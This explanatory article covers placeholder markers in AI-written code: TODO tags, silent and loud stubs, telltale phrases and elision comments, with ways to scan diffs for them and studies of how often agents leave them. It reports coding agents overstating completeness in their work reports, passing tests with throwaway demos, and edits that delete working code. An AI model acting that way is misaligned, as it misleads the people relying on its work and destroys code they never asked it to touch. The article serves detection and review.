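# Placeholder markers and telltale comments in AI-generated code: how to scan for them and what the scan misses

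## What placeholder markers are and what a scan for them can show

Placeholder markers are comments and code constructs that mark part of a program as unfinished, such as a TODO comment or a function with nothing inside it. Programmers have left them in code for decades. AI coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands in response to requests in ordinary English, leave them too, sometimes in work they report as complete. A short script can search a proposed change for markers in seconds, which makes it an obvious first check on an agent's work. A clean result is harder to interpret, because an agent can leave work unfinished without leaving a marker.

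### One converter, three ways

Suppose someone asks an agent for a function that converts euros to dollars at the current exchange rate, and gets this Python code back:

```python
def eur_to_usd(amount):
    # TODO: fetch the current rate
    return amount * 1.08
```

The function never looks up a rate. It multiplies by 1.08 whatever the market does, so on a day when a euro costs $1.17, a conversion of 10,000 euros comes out $900 too low. The agent could have written the same thing with a chattier comment:

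```python
def eur_to_usd(amount):
    # In a real implementation this would call an API
    return amount * 1.08
```

or with none:

```python
def eur_to_usd(amount):
    return amount * 1.08
```

Python ignores comments, so all three versions run identically. A test that converts 100 euros and checks for a positive number passes on each.

Each version is a *substitution*, meaning the agent delivered a stub, a mock, a fixed value or a simplified version in place of the functionality the requester wanted. (A stub is a function with the right name but little or no working code. A mock imitates an outside service, usually so that tests can run without it.) Whether something counts as a substitution depends on the request as much as on the code. If the person had asked for a demo with a made-up rate, the last version would be a good answer without any changes.

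A *marker* is any text or construct in the code that identifies the code as unfinished. The TODO is a tag, a conventional keyword for unfinished work. "In a real implementation" is a telltale phrase, ordinary wording that reveals a stand-in. The version without a comment has no marker. The *marked share* is the fraction of substitutions in a body of code that carry at least one marker. For these three converters, it is two thirds.

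Some markers are code rather than comments. An empty function body is one, and here is another:

```python
def eur_to_usd(amount):
    raise NotImplementedError("no live rates yet")
```

This is a *loud stub*, an unfinished function that raises an error when the program calls it. The three fixed-rate converters are *silent stubs*. They return a plausible value, and the program keeps running. Other silent stubs return nothing. "Silent" describes what happens when the program runs, so a silent stub can still have a TODO comment above it.

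Freno (2026), in a set of instructions for a code-scanning agent, treats silent stubs as the dangerous ones because the program compiles, runs and returns a wrong answer without any visible failure. The agent is meant to recommend converting silent stubs into loud ones, and only to keep track of stubs that are already loud. This ranking of the harm is sensible, but the more harmful stubs are also harder to find. A search for one error name catches many loud stubs, while a silent stub such as `return amount * 1.08` looks like any other line of arithmetic.

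A scan also has to cover more than comments. In *Decalage* (2026), a study of code from small language models, 27.8% of the generated functions were stubs under a general prompt and 28.5% under a prompt that asked for secure code. Most of those stubs had empty bodies, which made up 18.2% of all functions. Placeholders with wording such as "in a real implementation" were rarer, at 4.8% to 9.9% of functions for one of the models, Qwen 3B. The overall stub rate does not carry over to commercial coding agents, which use far stronger models, but the mix is still informative because a search of the comments alone would have missed most of the stubs.

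### How a change reaches the shared code

Most checks for markers run on a proposed change rather than on a whole program. A *diff* lists, line by line, what a change adds and removes. For the converter, it would show two or three added lines. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a *pull request* as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same project) into another. Reviewers see a description, the diff and the results of any automated checks on one page, and can comment on individual lines before anyone merges the change. An *agent-written pull request* is one that an AI coding agent writes and submits.

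A *pre-commit hook* is a script that runs on the programmer's own machine just before Git, the version-control program, records a new snapshot of the code, called a commit. If the script exits with an error, Git cancels the commit, although the programmer can skip the script with a single option. *Continuous integration* (CI) is the practice of committing often to a shared repository, where a server builds and tests the code after each change. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the results appear in the pull request. A marker scan can run in either place, and it is called a *gate* if it must pass before a commit or merge can go ahead.

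### Self-admitted technical debt

Researchers studied these markers under another name well before agents wrote code. In 1992 Ward Cunningham compared not-quite-right code to a debt, because a team saves time now by shipping something temporary or incomplete, but has more work to do later. In 2014 Potdar and Shihab studied developers' written admissions of such debt. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) reports that the two read 101,762 comments from four large open-source systems and identified 62 patterns that signal trouble. Some are conventional, such as "hack" and "fixme", and others are expressions of doubt, such as "hope everything will work". Potdar and Shihab called such admitted debt *self-admitted technical debt* (SATD), meaning shortcomings in code that its author acknowledges in writing, usually in a comment. They found it in up to 31% of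 files.

Requirement debt, where a comment records that a function, method or class is incomplete, is the type of SATD closest to a marked stub. *TODO* (Al Mujahid and Imran, 2026) gives the example of a function in a public repository that has the note "TODO created by Gemini" and only prints "TODO implement me". The developer had commented out the whole function. Coding agents also write SATD comments themselves. *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents* (Brahmi, Ouni and colleagues, 2026) analysed 525 of them and found mostly requirement and design debt.

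*Who (Self) Admits Technical Debt?* (2020) points out that, despite the "self" in "self-admitted technical debt", Potdar and Shihab never required the person who admits a shortcoming to be the person who wrote the code. A developer who discovers next month that the agent's converter uses a fixed rate may well add a TODO above it. A survey of the repository would then count the converter as marked, even though a gate that examined the original pull request would have found no such comment.

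A substitution differs from ordinary technical debt in what the requester knows. A team that takes a shortcut to meet a deadline does so knowingly and can plan the repair, but the person who asked for live exchange rates believes that the function fetches them. If the agent clearly states in its closing message that it used a fixed rate because it had no access to a rate service, most of the problem goes away, leaving ordinary technical debt.

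Agents' closing messages often lack that candour, though. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies agents' false or misleading claims and finds that 235 (69.3%) overstate how far the agent succeeded at its task. The largest group of these, 110 claims, overstate completeness. In one case, an agent asked to put a dropdown list of domains on a page updated one form and the server code behind it, got the program to build and reported "All changes are in place". The page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured something similar for file reviews, which differ from writing code but let the agent's claims be checked against its transcript. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those incomplete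 runs, or more than half of all runs, they either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

Pull request descriptions have the same weakness, though badly mismatched ones seem to be uncommon. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) scored 23,247 agent-written pull requests for agreement between description and code, and flagged 406 (1.7%). Of the 432 partial or complete mismatches that the team sorted by hand, 45.4% had descriptions that claimed changes the code did not contain. Reviewers accepted 115 of the flagged pull requests (28.3%), against 80.0% of the rest, which suggests that people often notice a problem. The best argument for searching a diff for TODOs is that one may be the only accurate statement about the work that a reviewer gets.

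### Precision and recall

A scan's *precision* is the fraction of its hits that are real markers, and its *recall* is the fraction of the real markers that it finds. Suppose a batch of changes contains 10 markers, and a scan reports 12 places, of which nine are real markers and three are false alarms. The false alarms might include a variable named `todo_list` in a task-planning app, or a function in an abstract class that raises `NotImplementedError` because Python programmers conventionally declare an interface that way. The scan's precision is 9/12, or 75%, and its recall is 9/10, or 90%.

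Adding "for now" to the list of search phrases will catch some admissions that the shorter list missed, but it will also flag many harmless comments.

Precision is much easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to read the hits. Al Mujahid and Imran searched 6,540 comments that mention AI tools for four tags (TODO, FIXME, HACK and XXX) and got 96 hits. They read all 96 and excluded 15, ten because the developer had not used AI and five because the comment contained no admission of debt. The remaining 81 give a precision of 84% for finding admitted debt where the developer had used AI. If the tags only need to signal debt, just the five are false positives, and precision is about 95%. The search's recall is unknown. Measuring it would require reading the other 6,444 comments for admissions of debt that use none of the four tags.

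Gong and colleagues measured the precision and recall of their mismatch score on 600 pull requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand. Precision was 0.742 and recall was 0.548, so about a quarter of the flags were wrong and the score missed nearly half of the real mismatches. The 1.7% is the rate of flags. The true rate of mismatches is probably higher, because missed mismatches outnumbered false flags in the labelled sample.

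### Recall is not the marked share

Someone running a marker scan usually wants to know how much of the unfinished work it catches, and none of these numbers measures that. If each of the 10 markers in the earlier batch sits on a different substitution, and the batch contains 40 substitutions in all, the marked share is 10/40, or 25%. The scan has 90% recall on markers but has found only 9 of the 40 substitutions.

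In general, let *S* be the number of substitutions, *M* the number of them that carry a marker and *F* the number of marked ones that the scan finds. Then

*F*/*S* = (*F*/*M*) × (*M*/*S*)

The left-hand side is the fraction of all substitutions that the scan catches. The right-hand side is the scan's recall times the share of substitutions that are marked. Recall is counted per marked substitution, so a TODO above a loud stub does not count twice. Here the scan catches 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225 of all substitutions.

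A better scan can raise only the recall. With a perfect list of tags and phrases, this scan would find 10 substitutions instead of 9 and would still miss the other 30, which have no marker. The marked share limits what any such scan can find, and it depends on how agents write code.

The share of substitutions that are marked also determines how much a clean result should reassure a reviewer. For example, 200 of 2,000 pull requests might contain one substitution each. If 25% of those substitutions are marked and the scan has a recall of 90% on marked ones, it catches 45, ignoring false alarms. Of the 1,955 pull requests that pass, 155 still contain a substitution, or 7.9%, compared with 10% before the scan. If 90% are marked and recall is the same, the scan catches 162 and the rate among those that pass drops to 2.1%, but the reviewer sees the same green tick in both cases.

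Measuring the marked share takes more work than measuring recall. For recall, a person can read the code and its comments and count the admissions. For the marked share, they also have to know what the requester asked for and check whether the code does it, including code that looks finished. A search may have nothing to match even when the gap between the request and the code is large. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that could check their work against the tests as they went. They passed those tests with a throwaway demo, while the library that the task called for was unused or missing. The gap can also be a few lines long. In one database task in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes. Two tests of this requirement passed, and the agent announced "All tasks complete."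 But when a table already had a key made of several columns, the function returned early, as finished code often does, and skipped the step that ensured the indexes.

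## Which tags, stub bodies and phrases to look for

The markers that agents leave mostly fall into five groups: tags, stubs that raise an error, empty bodies, telltale phrases and *elision comments*, which stand in for omitted code (for example "... existing code ..."). The groups differ in what happens when the program runs and in how often good code contains the same text, so some hits deserve far more attention than others.

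### Tags

```python
def shipping_cost(parcel):
    # TODO: look up the carrier's price
    return 4.99
```

Every parcel costs $4.99 to ship, with or without the comment.

Programmers never settled on exact meanings for the tags. *PEP 350* (Elliott, 2005) proposed a standard set for Python, but Python's developers rejected the proposal because they didn't want to make the standard library follow the standard. Its definitions are still a fair guide to usage. TODO marks informal tasks and pending features, FIXME marks problematic or ugly code that needs cleaning up, and HACK marks temporary code such as a workaround for a known problem. Elliott treated XXX as a synonym of FIXME but noted that Sun, the company behind Java, considered XXX more severe. TODO points most directly to missing work, because FIXME and HACK usually mark code that already does something. Two rarer tags on Elliott's list,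 TBD and NYI (not yet implemented), also suggest missing work.

The words after the tag matter more than the tag. "TODO: look up the carrier's price" describes the function's whole purpose, whereas "TODO: cache the result" proposes an improvement to something that may already work. The 81 AI-related comments that Al Mujahid and Imran kept varied widely. In 34 of them, AI-assisted code had made a developer aware of possible debt, as in "TODO: AI Generated, please check the fields", and most of these concerned testing or design. Developers blamed the AI for causing the debt in only 22, and just six of those were about incomplete requirements. In another 19, the AI tool had offered a way to fix something.

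A TODO can also be an instruction to the agent. Google's *Introducing Finish Changes and Outlines* tells developers that they can prompt the Gemini coding assistant by typing `// TODO:` and an instruction into the file, so a leftover TODO may describe work the assistant has already done. Other tags track known problems, as in Ubuntu's *XXX policy*, which has programmers write XXX with a name, a date and a bug number wherever code needs follow-up. A reviewer should check that the ticket exists. If it does, the team already has a record of the problem, and the tag is weaker evidence of a hidden gap.

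### Loud stubs

```
raise NotImplementedError("refunds")    # Python
todo!("refunds")                        // Rust
TODO("refunds")                         // Kotlin
throw new Error("Not implemented")      // JavaScript
```

Unless code further up handles the error, each of these lines ends the program or the current request.

Raising an error is the safest way for unfinished code to fail, because the code stops before it can return a wrong result. If a shop's `refund` function raises an error, the customer sees an error page and the function's name appears in the log. If it returns "refunded" without moving any money, the shop may find out only when a customer complains weeks later. The error also makes any test that calls the stub fail. The test that converts 100 euros and checks for a positive number passes on all three fixed-rate converters, but fails on the one that raises `NotImplementedError`.

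A stub that crashes the program does so only when something calls it, though. Rust's *Macro todo* explains that `todo!()` lets unfinished code pass the type checker, and gives an example in which two of a type's three methods consist of `todo!()`. The program runs because it calls only the other one. An agent could likewise deliver an application that compiles, starts and passes a thin set of tests even though several features crash on first use.

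A broad error handler can also silence a loud stub:

```python
try:
    rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD")
except Exception:
    rate = 1.08
```

Python's `NotImplementedError` is an ordinary exception, so this handler catches it. If `fetch_rate` is a stub that raises it, the program behaves exactly like the fixed-rate converter, using 1.08 every time without anyone seeing an error.

Outside base classes, a stub that raises an error is strong evidence of unfinished work. Python's *Built-in Exceptions* gives `NotImplementedError` two proper uses. It can mark code still under development, or an abstract method, which a base class declares and its subclasses must implement. In an abstract method, the error belongs in the finished program.

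Rust has two macros for unfinished code. `todo!()` fails with the message "not yet implemented" and signals that the author intends to write the code. `unimplemented!()` fails with "not implemented" and doesn't signal that intention. According to Rust's *Macro unimplemented*, this macro is useful when an interface requires several methods and the programmer doesn't plan to use them all. Klocwork's *RS.CLIPPY.TODO*, a copy of the documentation for a Rust check that flags `todo!()`, advises programmers to finish the code or consider `unimplemented!()` instead. A search needs both names, because an agent can clear that warning by switching macros without finishing the function.

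In Kotlin, `TODO("refunds")` is a function call that throws an error, while `// TODO refunds` is a comment that does nothing. JavaScript has no built-in error type for missing code, so programmers throw a general error, and only the message shows that code is missing. Freno therefore includes variants such as "not implemented yet", along with C#'s `NotImplementedException`. In an asynchronous JavaScript function, the error becomes a rejected promise (a record that the operation failed). If no code handles the rejection, a web page keeps running and the error appears only in the browser's developer console.

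### Empty bodies

```python
def send_receipt(order):
    pass
```

Python requires at least one statement in a function body, and `pass` meets that requirement. Python's *The pass statement* defines it as a null operation and gives the example of "a function that does nothing (yet)". The function still returns `None`, because Python ends every function with an instruction to do so, as *Unravelling the `pass` statement* explains. A body containing only an ellipsis (`...`) or `return None` has the same effect. In JavaScript, a function with an empty body returns `undefined`.

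Whether anyone notices depends on what the caller does with the result:

```python
def checkout(order):
    charge_card(order)
    send_receipt(order)
    return "Thank you!"
```

`checkout` calls `send_receipt` to email a receipt and ignores the return value. The shop charges the card and thanks the customer, but no receipt goes out and no error appears. If the currency converter had a `pass` body instead, a caller that added a delivery fee to the result would crash at once, because Python cannot add a number to `None`.

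Missing values are harder to notice in JavaScript because adding a number to them doesn't raise an error. Adding 5 to `undefined` gives `NaN` (not a number), which looks wrong on an invoice. But adding 5 to `null` gives 5, so if a price function returns `null`, the total can include only the delivery fee.

An empty body can also go unnoticed when the function is used in a condition. A Python function containing only `pass` returns `None`, which counts as false. If `is_banned(user)` is written this way, a site that checks `if is_banned(user)` before turning people away lets everyone in. Empty functions that should detect a problem therefore deserve a close look, because the code that calls them continues as if there were no problem.

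Stricter type checking removes some of these cases. Java and Go compilers reject an empty body in a function that must return a value. The remaining empty bodies are in functions that return nothing, so their callers have no result to check.

A function body that only returns an empty or zero value can also be a stub. Freno lists `return 0`, `return ""`, `return []` and `return {}` among the silent stubs. If a shop's search function consists of `return []`, the page shows no matching products, as if the shop didn't stock them. But working code often returns such values too. A cache lookup may return `null` when it finds nothing, and the sum of an empty list is zero. One of these lines is worth checking when it is the entire function, but it is weak evidence of a stub inside a longer one.

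Empty bodies in general are moderate evidence of substitution. Python programmers use `pass` and `...` for constructors with nothing to set up and for definitions that only describe an interface. JavaScript programmers supply an empty function when a library requires a callback and they want nothing to happen. ESLint's *no-empty-function* notes that readers have to guess whether an empty function is intentional and recommends a comment inside, but any comment satisfies its check, including a TODO.

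NoEllipsis, a command-line checker for incomplete AI-written code, reports a bare ellipsis body as an error but a `pass` body only as a warning. The two run identically, so the difference makes sense only as a guess that the ellipsis is more likely to be a leftover. The guess is reasonable, since people and models also use three dots to abbreviate code. NoEllipsis gives a function that only raises `NotImplementedError` the same warning as `pass`, although it is much less dangerous because it raises an error when called. When setting priorities, it helps to judge how likely a marker is to mean missing work separately from how much harm the missing work does if nobody notices.

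### Telltale phrases

```python
def charge_card(card, amount):
    # In production this would call the payment API
    return {"status": "success"}
```

The line below the comment reports a successful payment every time, and the shop ships goods that nobody has paid for.

In *Suggestion for model improvement*, a post on Google's developer forum, Rollins complained that Gemini 3 wrote "in a real implementation we would" and inserted heavily simplified code, even after a prompt explained that the code was for production. Rollins asked for at least a warning whenever the model used a placeholder. A later complaint, *Gemini 3.5 Pro (and Flash sometimes) refuses to produce complete code*, described the same tendency as feeling like the default behaviour. These posts show that the phrases turn up in real work, but not how often, because people rarely start a thread about complete code.

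Sorting the phrases by what their author admits is useful because each admission calls for a different check.

| What the author admits | Typical wordings | Are the words common in sound code? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing integration | "would call the API here", "in a real implementation", "in production this would" | Rare outside tutorials |
| Simplified logic | "simplified for demonstration", "basic implementation", "this is a simple" | "Simple" and "simplified" are; "for demonstration" is not |
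| Invented data | "mock data for now", "fake", "dummy", "simulated", "placeholder" | Yes, above all in tests and web forms |
| Postponement | "for now", "temporary", "quick hack", "good enough for now" | Yes, except "quick hack" |

Several of these phrases come from AntiSlop's *Introduction* and from sloplint. Both tools search code for signs of AI shortcuts. AntiSlop puts "in production this would" under deferral and "in a real world" under hedging, although both usually mean that the real code is missing.

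**Missing integration** is the strongest evidence of a placeholder among the four, because "would" describes code that does not exist. The reviewer can confirm this by checking that the network request or database query described in the comment is absent. Searching for "would" alone also returns ordinary comments like "sorting here would be slower", so it is more useful to search for "would" together with "real", "production" or "actual".

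**Simplified logic** takes more judgement:

```python
def is_valid_email(address):
    # Simplified for demonstration
    return "@" in address
```

A validator that accepts a lone "@" as an email address may be fine for a classroom exercise, so the reviewer has to compare the code with the request. The word "simple" is often praise, as in "a simple loop is fast enough here". AntiSlop uses the stem "simplif" to catch several forms of the word at once, but the stem also matches a function that simplifies fractions.

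**Invented data** is easy to spot once a reviewer looks at the values, with or without a comment about mock data. For example, a function might return the same $49.99 order for every customer. *Finding Plotholes in AI-Assisted Code* describes a less obvious case, a function for getting a machine's network address that contained a placeholder address. It was one of 11 findings from running Plothole, a tool that uses a language model to find unfinished code, on a project of 98 files.

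Words that suggest invented data also have many legitimate uses. "Placeholder" is the HTML attribute for the grey hint in an empty text box, "dummy variable" is a standard term in statistics, and simulated annealing is an optimisation method. The file's location helps a lot in telling these uses from fake data. "Mock" is normal in a test folder, because tests need mocks, but alarming in payment code.

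**Postponement** is the weakest admission. "Keep the old format for now so that existing apps still work" records a sensible decision about finished code. Programs create temporary files constantly, and a search for the bare letters "temp" also hits "temperature", "template" and "attempt". What follows the phrase can still be serious:

```python
def verify_signature(message, signature):
    # Skip the check for now
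    return True
```

The phrase "for now" is weak evidence of placeholder code by itself, but much stronger evidence next to a verb like "skip" or a noun like "mock data". By default, AntiSlop searches only for stubs and critical placeholders, and users have to choose a broader profile to search for the rest. The narrow default is sensible for a check that can block other people's work.

A placeholder comment can also remain after working code has replaced the placeholder. In another project, Plothole reported that a login check did not properly validate API keys (secret codes that programs use to identify themselves). The comment read "For debugging: ensure we have a non-empty API key", but the code below it looked up the key's owner in the user database and rejected unknown keys. The post's author suspected that the code had started as a debugging check and grown into the real one. Because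 a comment can be wrong about working code, a reviewer has to read the code below a telltale phrase before acting on it.

### Elision comments

In a chat, "... existing code ..." is a helpful abbreviation. A person who asks how to change one line of a long file doesn't want the whole file back, and knows to keep the parts the answer leaves out. But an editing tool may write the comment into the file in place of the code.

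Suppose a working converter refuses to use an exchange rate more than a day old, and someone asks an agent to round the result to cents:

```diff
 def eur_to_usd(amount):
     rate = fetch_rate("EUR", "USD")
-    if rate.age_hours > 24:
-        raise StaleRateError()
-    return amount * rate.value
+    # ... existing checks ...
+    return round(amount * rate.value, 2)
```

The agent added the rounding but deleted the check, and its new comment refers to checks that no longer exist. The function passes any test of the rounding and returns correct results until the rate service starts returning an old price.

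A TODO or a stub usually stands where new code should be, so at worst the requester doesn't get the new feature. But an elision comment can remove a working feature that nobody asked the agent to touch.

Large deletions are often easier to notice than small ones. If the comment replaces a Python function's entire body, Python can't load the file, because a comment doesn't count as a statement. If it replaces half a file, the program soon fails because it can't find the missing functions. But JavaScript accepts a function body that contains only a comment, and the function returns `undefined`. The example above is harder to catch because the remaining lines still form a working function.

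Users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reported the problem in its Composer feature. In *Composer applies comments like // rest of code*, sebastianhoitz described comments indicating that code would stay unchanged, which then overwrote that code. In *[... rest of the file remains unchanged ...]*, a user of version 0.43.6, from late 2024, reported that Composer kept deleting existing code and showing that message in its place. Both posts concern old software, and neither reports how often this happened.

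Developers of other tools have planned or built hooks and checks against this risk. claudekit's *Task Breakdown* (2025), a plan for an add-on to the coding agent Claude Code, warns that such edits destroy working code and that someone then has to restore it by hand from the Git history. Git can restore the earlier version only if someone committed it.

The wording of placeholder comments varies. claudekit looks for comments that start with three dots or with words such as "rest of", "existing" or "same as", and for bracketed notes such as "[Component code]". The coding agent library koda_core has a list of 14 phrases, including "unchanged methods" and "remaining implementation", and requires three dots after the phrase. It therefore catches "rest of code ..." but misses "... existing code ...", where dots come first. A good list covers both orders, as well as phrases without dots, such as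 sloplint's "omitted for brevity".

In a source file, an elision comment is very strong evidence that code is missing. Most false positives are in documentation. For example, claudekit's plan uses "// ... existing hooks" to show how to add one entry to a list, and any programmer following the plan will understand it. Three dots alone are not evidence of missing code, because JavaScript uses them in ordinary code such as `...args`. An elision comment may also have been in the file before the agent edited it, and koda_core allows an edit to keep such a comment.

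### The catalogue in one table

Strength of evidence here is a rough judgement of how likely a reviewer who reads the surrounding function is to find that requested or existing work is missing. It applies to non-test code and doesn't account for how much harm the missing work would do.

| Marker | Run-time effect | Strength of evidence | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TODO, TBD, NYI | None | Moderate; strong if it names the requested work | Later improvement |
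| FIXME, HACK, XXX | None | Weak | Known flaw, working code |
| Python `NotImplementedError` | Raises an error when called | Strong | Abstract method |
| Rust `todo!()`, Kotlin `TODO()` | Raises an error when called | Strong | Work in progress |
| Rust `unimplemented!()` | Raises an error when called | Moderate | Method nobody needs |
| JavaScript "Not implemented" error | Raises an error when called | Strong | Base-class method |
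| `pass`, `...`, empty braces | Does nothing; returns `None` or `undefined` | Moderate | Interface or unused callback |
| Body is only `return None`, `[]` or `0` | Returns a plausible value | Moderate | Genuine default |
| "In a real implementation", "would call the API" | None; code below often returns a plausible value | Strong | Tutorial code |
| "Simplified for demonstration" | None; code below handles only easy cases | Strong | Requested demo |
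| "Mock data", "dummy", "placeholder" | None; code below often returns invented values | Moderate | Test data, form hints |
| "For now", "temporary" | None | Weak | Deliberate interim choice |
| "... existing code ..." | None; any code it replaced no longer runs | Very strong | Documentation example |

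## How often AI-written code admits to being unfinished

Researchers have counted admissions of unfinished work in AI-related code several times, but none of them measured the share of agent-written changes that contain a marker. The counts differ in what they cover and in who wrote the comments. A rough calculation from the most relevant count suggests that 1% or 2% of agents' pull requests in mid-2025 had such a comment, but the true figure could easily be lower or higher.

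### Counting the comments

The best place to look is AIDev (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), a public dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The pull requests come from 116,211 repositories and were submitted up to 1 August 2025. The dataset includes the code changes for only 33,596 of them, from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark or a like). For the rest, it has only descriptive data such as the title, the description and the dates.

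According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the AIDev dataset identifies an agent's work by its bot account, labels that agent platforms attach, and data in the commits, so it misses code that a developer copies from an agent and submits under their own name. Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests (65%) and Claude Code only 459, so an overall rate from this dataset would mostly describe Codex as it was in mid-2025.

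In *Characterizing Self-Admitted Technical Debt Generated by AI Coding Agents*, Brahmi and colleagues sorted 525 agent-written comments from AIDev into 34 topics in 10 categories and compared them with comments by people. The agents' comments were slightly more technical, but both kinds often described a problem without explaining clearly how to solve it. Some categories were new, including debt in infrastructure, build pipelines and dependencies, and debt that arose from how the agent interpreted the developer's prompt. A comment about interpretation can be very useful to a reviewer. For example, if an agent notes that it took "current rate" to mean yesterday's closing rate, the reviewer knows to check whether the developer meant that.

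The paper's abstract omits the number of pull requests the team searched and the method for detecting the comments. As a rough estimate, if the team searched all 33,596 AIDev pull requests that come with code, and each comment was in a different one, then 525 pull requests, or 1.6%, contained an admission. The share was lower if some pull requests had several comments. It was higher if the team searched only part of the set, analysed only a sample of the comments it found, or used a detector that missed many.

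This figure would differ from the hit rate of a marker scan even if it were exact. It leaves out empty bodies and errors such as `NotImplementedError` unless a comment accompanies them. It also includes design debt, where the code may do everything the requester wanted, but clumsily.

An agent also may not have written every TODO that its diff adds. When it moves a function to another file, it may move a TODO that a developer wrote above the function years earlier, and the diff shows the comment as a new line. A scan of finished pull requests also misses any TODO that was removed in a later commit. The pull requests with code contain 88,576 commits, between two and three each on average, so an agent may write a TODO in the first commit and replace it with working code in the second, after a reviewer complains. Finding that TODO would require searching the individual commits.

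The 81 comments that Al Mujahid and Imran found among 6,540, or 1.2%, can't be used as a rate for agents. They ran 196 searches on GitHub for Python and JavaScript comments that combine a word such as "ChatGPT" or "Copilot" with a verb such as "generated" or "suggested". The searches would have missed the comment in the currency converter, "TODO: fetch the current rate", even if an agent wrote it. The researchers also removed duplicates, so a comment such as "generated by ChatGPT" counts once however many files contain it.

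Most of the 81 comments read as developers' notes about code they got from an AI tool, such as "TODO: test this Copilot generated code", so they are evidence of how developers handle such code. Of these comments, 33 concern design, 17 incomplete requirements, 17 testing, 11 defects and three documentation. Testing accounts for 21%, compared with about 2% in an earlier study of debt comments in general. Al Mujahid and Imran suggest that developers take AI-written code into their projects and put off checking it. That may be right, but the sample is small, and developers who label code as AI-generated may be the ones who distrust it.

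*Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) is about software that uses language models, such as a chatbot's source code, not code that the models write.

### Counting problems in the code

A comment search misses empty functions that have no comment, so studies of the code itself are useful too. The largest, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), covers 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub repositories. It uses static analysis, which searches code for known problem patterns without running it. Each commit had a sign in its Git record, such as a bot's name or a "Co-authored-by" line, that Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had contributed.

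The team checked each changed file before and after the commit, using Pylint for Python, ESLint for JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep for security problems. They counted an issue as introduced if it was new and on a line the commit had changed. By this measure, 27,677 commits (9.1%) introduced at least one issue, and the range was from 7.5% of Copilot's commits to 14.8% of Gemini's. Two of the researchers checked 99 of the reported issues by hand and judged about 86% to be real.

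Most of the 484,366 issues (89.3%) were code smells, which are patterns that make code harder to maintain, such as unused variables. The 9.1% is therefore not a rate of unfinished work. The most common issue was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases. It can hide the error that a stub raises, but it is also common in finished code. In ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages, Claude Code wrote a file-loading step that ended in `except: pass`, so the program ignored any error in loading the file. A crude search for `pass` would report this line as an empty body, although the code above it loads the file.

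Pylint and ESLint both have optional or configurable rules that report TODO comments. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they turned on these rules or any rule for empty functions, and neither kind is among the most frequent rules they list. The fifth most frequent code smell had 19,796 cases, so a TODO rule can't have produced more than that. This limit is too loose to help much, because 19,796 cases in separate commits would be 6.5% of all commits.

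Some rules can catch a stub indirectly. If `is_banned(user)` only returns `False`, it never uses `user`, and Pylint can report the unused argument whether or not there is a comment. Liu and colleagues counted 24,357 unused arguments. Many finished functions also ignore an argument, often because a library always passes it, so the count is weak evidence of stubs until someone reads the functions.

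The study is more informative about what happens after a merge. Of the 464,900 issues that the team could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version of the repository. Age made little difference. Among issues more than nine months old, 22.8% had survived, compared with 21.3% of those less than three months old. Developers may fix an issue soon or not at all, but the two groups contain different issues and may not be comparable. The study also counted an issue as gone if its file had been deleted or rewritten, so not all of the missing issues were deliberately fixed.

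Even a bug that crashes the program can go unfixed for weeks, and a silent stub gives a maintainer far fewer clues. In Firecrawl, a popular tool for extracting data from websites, Devin wrote a call that passed a setting named `cache`, which the surrounding function had never defined. Every use of that function ended in an error, and the maintainer fixed it 42 days later.

The benchmark *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of empty function bodies in AI-written code. It tested six language models on writing whole Python repositories, with tasks drawn from 61 real projects. For each project, the models received a description of the requirements and diagrams naming the classes and functions to write. The team checked the results with about 50 tests per project.

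Some of the generated code had methods with the right names but no working code. One model produced a class called `AutonomousNavigation` that stored a starting position. Its methods for calculating a direction, moving and checking for arrival each contained only `pass`, so the vehicle would never move. The researchers also describe core modules with placeholder code that does nothing. They don't give counts for either kind of failure.

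The missing count can't be worked out from the test results. Failed assertions, where a function returns something other than what the test expects, made up 54.3% of the errors. Empty functions often fail this way, but so do functions with mistakes in them. In one of the benchmark's examples, a function should have returned the next serial number after a speed test. It had a body but no `return` statement, so the test received `None` instead of 2. An empty function would have produced much the same error log.

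*RealBench* is also dated. Its models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the best average test pass rate was only 19.39%. Today's coding agents are much stronger, and they can run the tests and notice a `None` before handing over the work. The benchmark shows that models sometimes fill in a design's outline but leave out the contents, which is a good reason to scan for empty bodies. It doesn't show how often current agents leave them empty.

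### Why models write markers

A language model learns to write code by predicting what comes next in a huge amount of existing code. Much of that code contains markers, though how much depends on what one counts. Potdar and Shihab's figure of up to 31% of files covers many kinds of admission, while a later search of 23.8 million Python files found only 36,381 comments that begin with "TODO", about one for every 650 files. Even at the lower rate, billions of lines of training code will contain many examples.

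Old markers also accumulate. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) reports that developers of scientific software eventually removed only 37.8% of the debt comments they introduced. Removal rates are higher in open-source software generally. Still, a repository copied for training contains this year's TODOs and unresolved ones from earlier years.

A model is also likely to write a placeholder when the file it is given is already full of them. *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?* (OBrien, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on this effect, which began with the search that found the 36,381 TODOs. The experiment used the GitHub Copilot of the time, which mainly completed code as a programmer typed.

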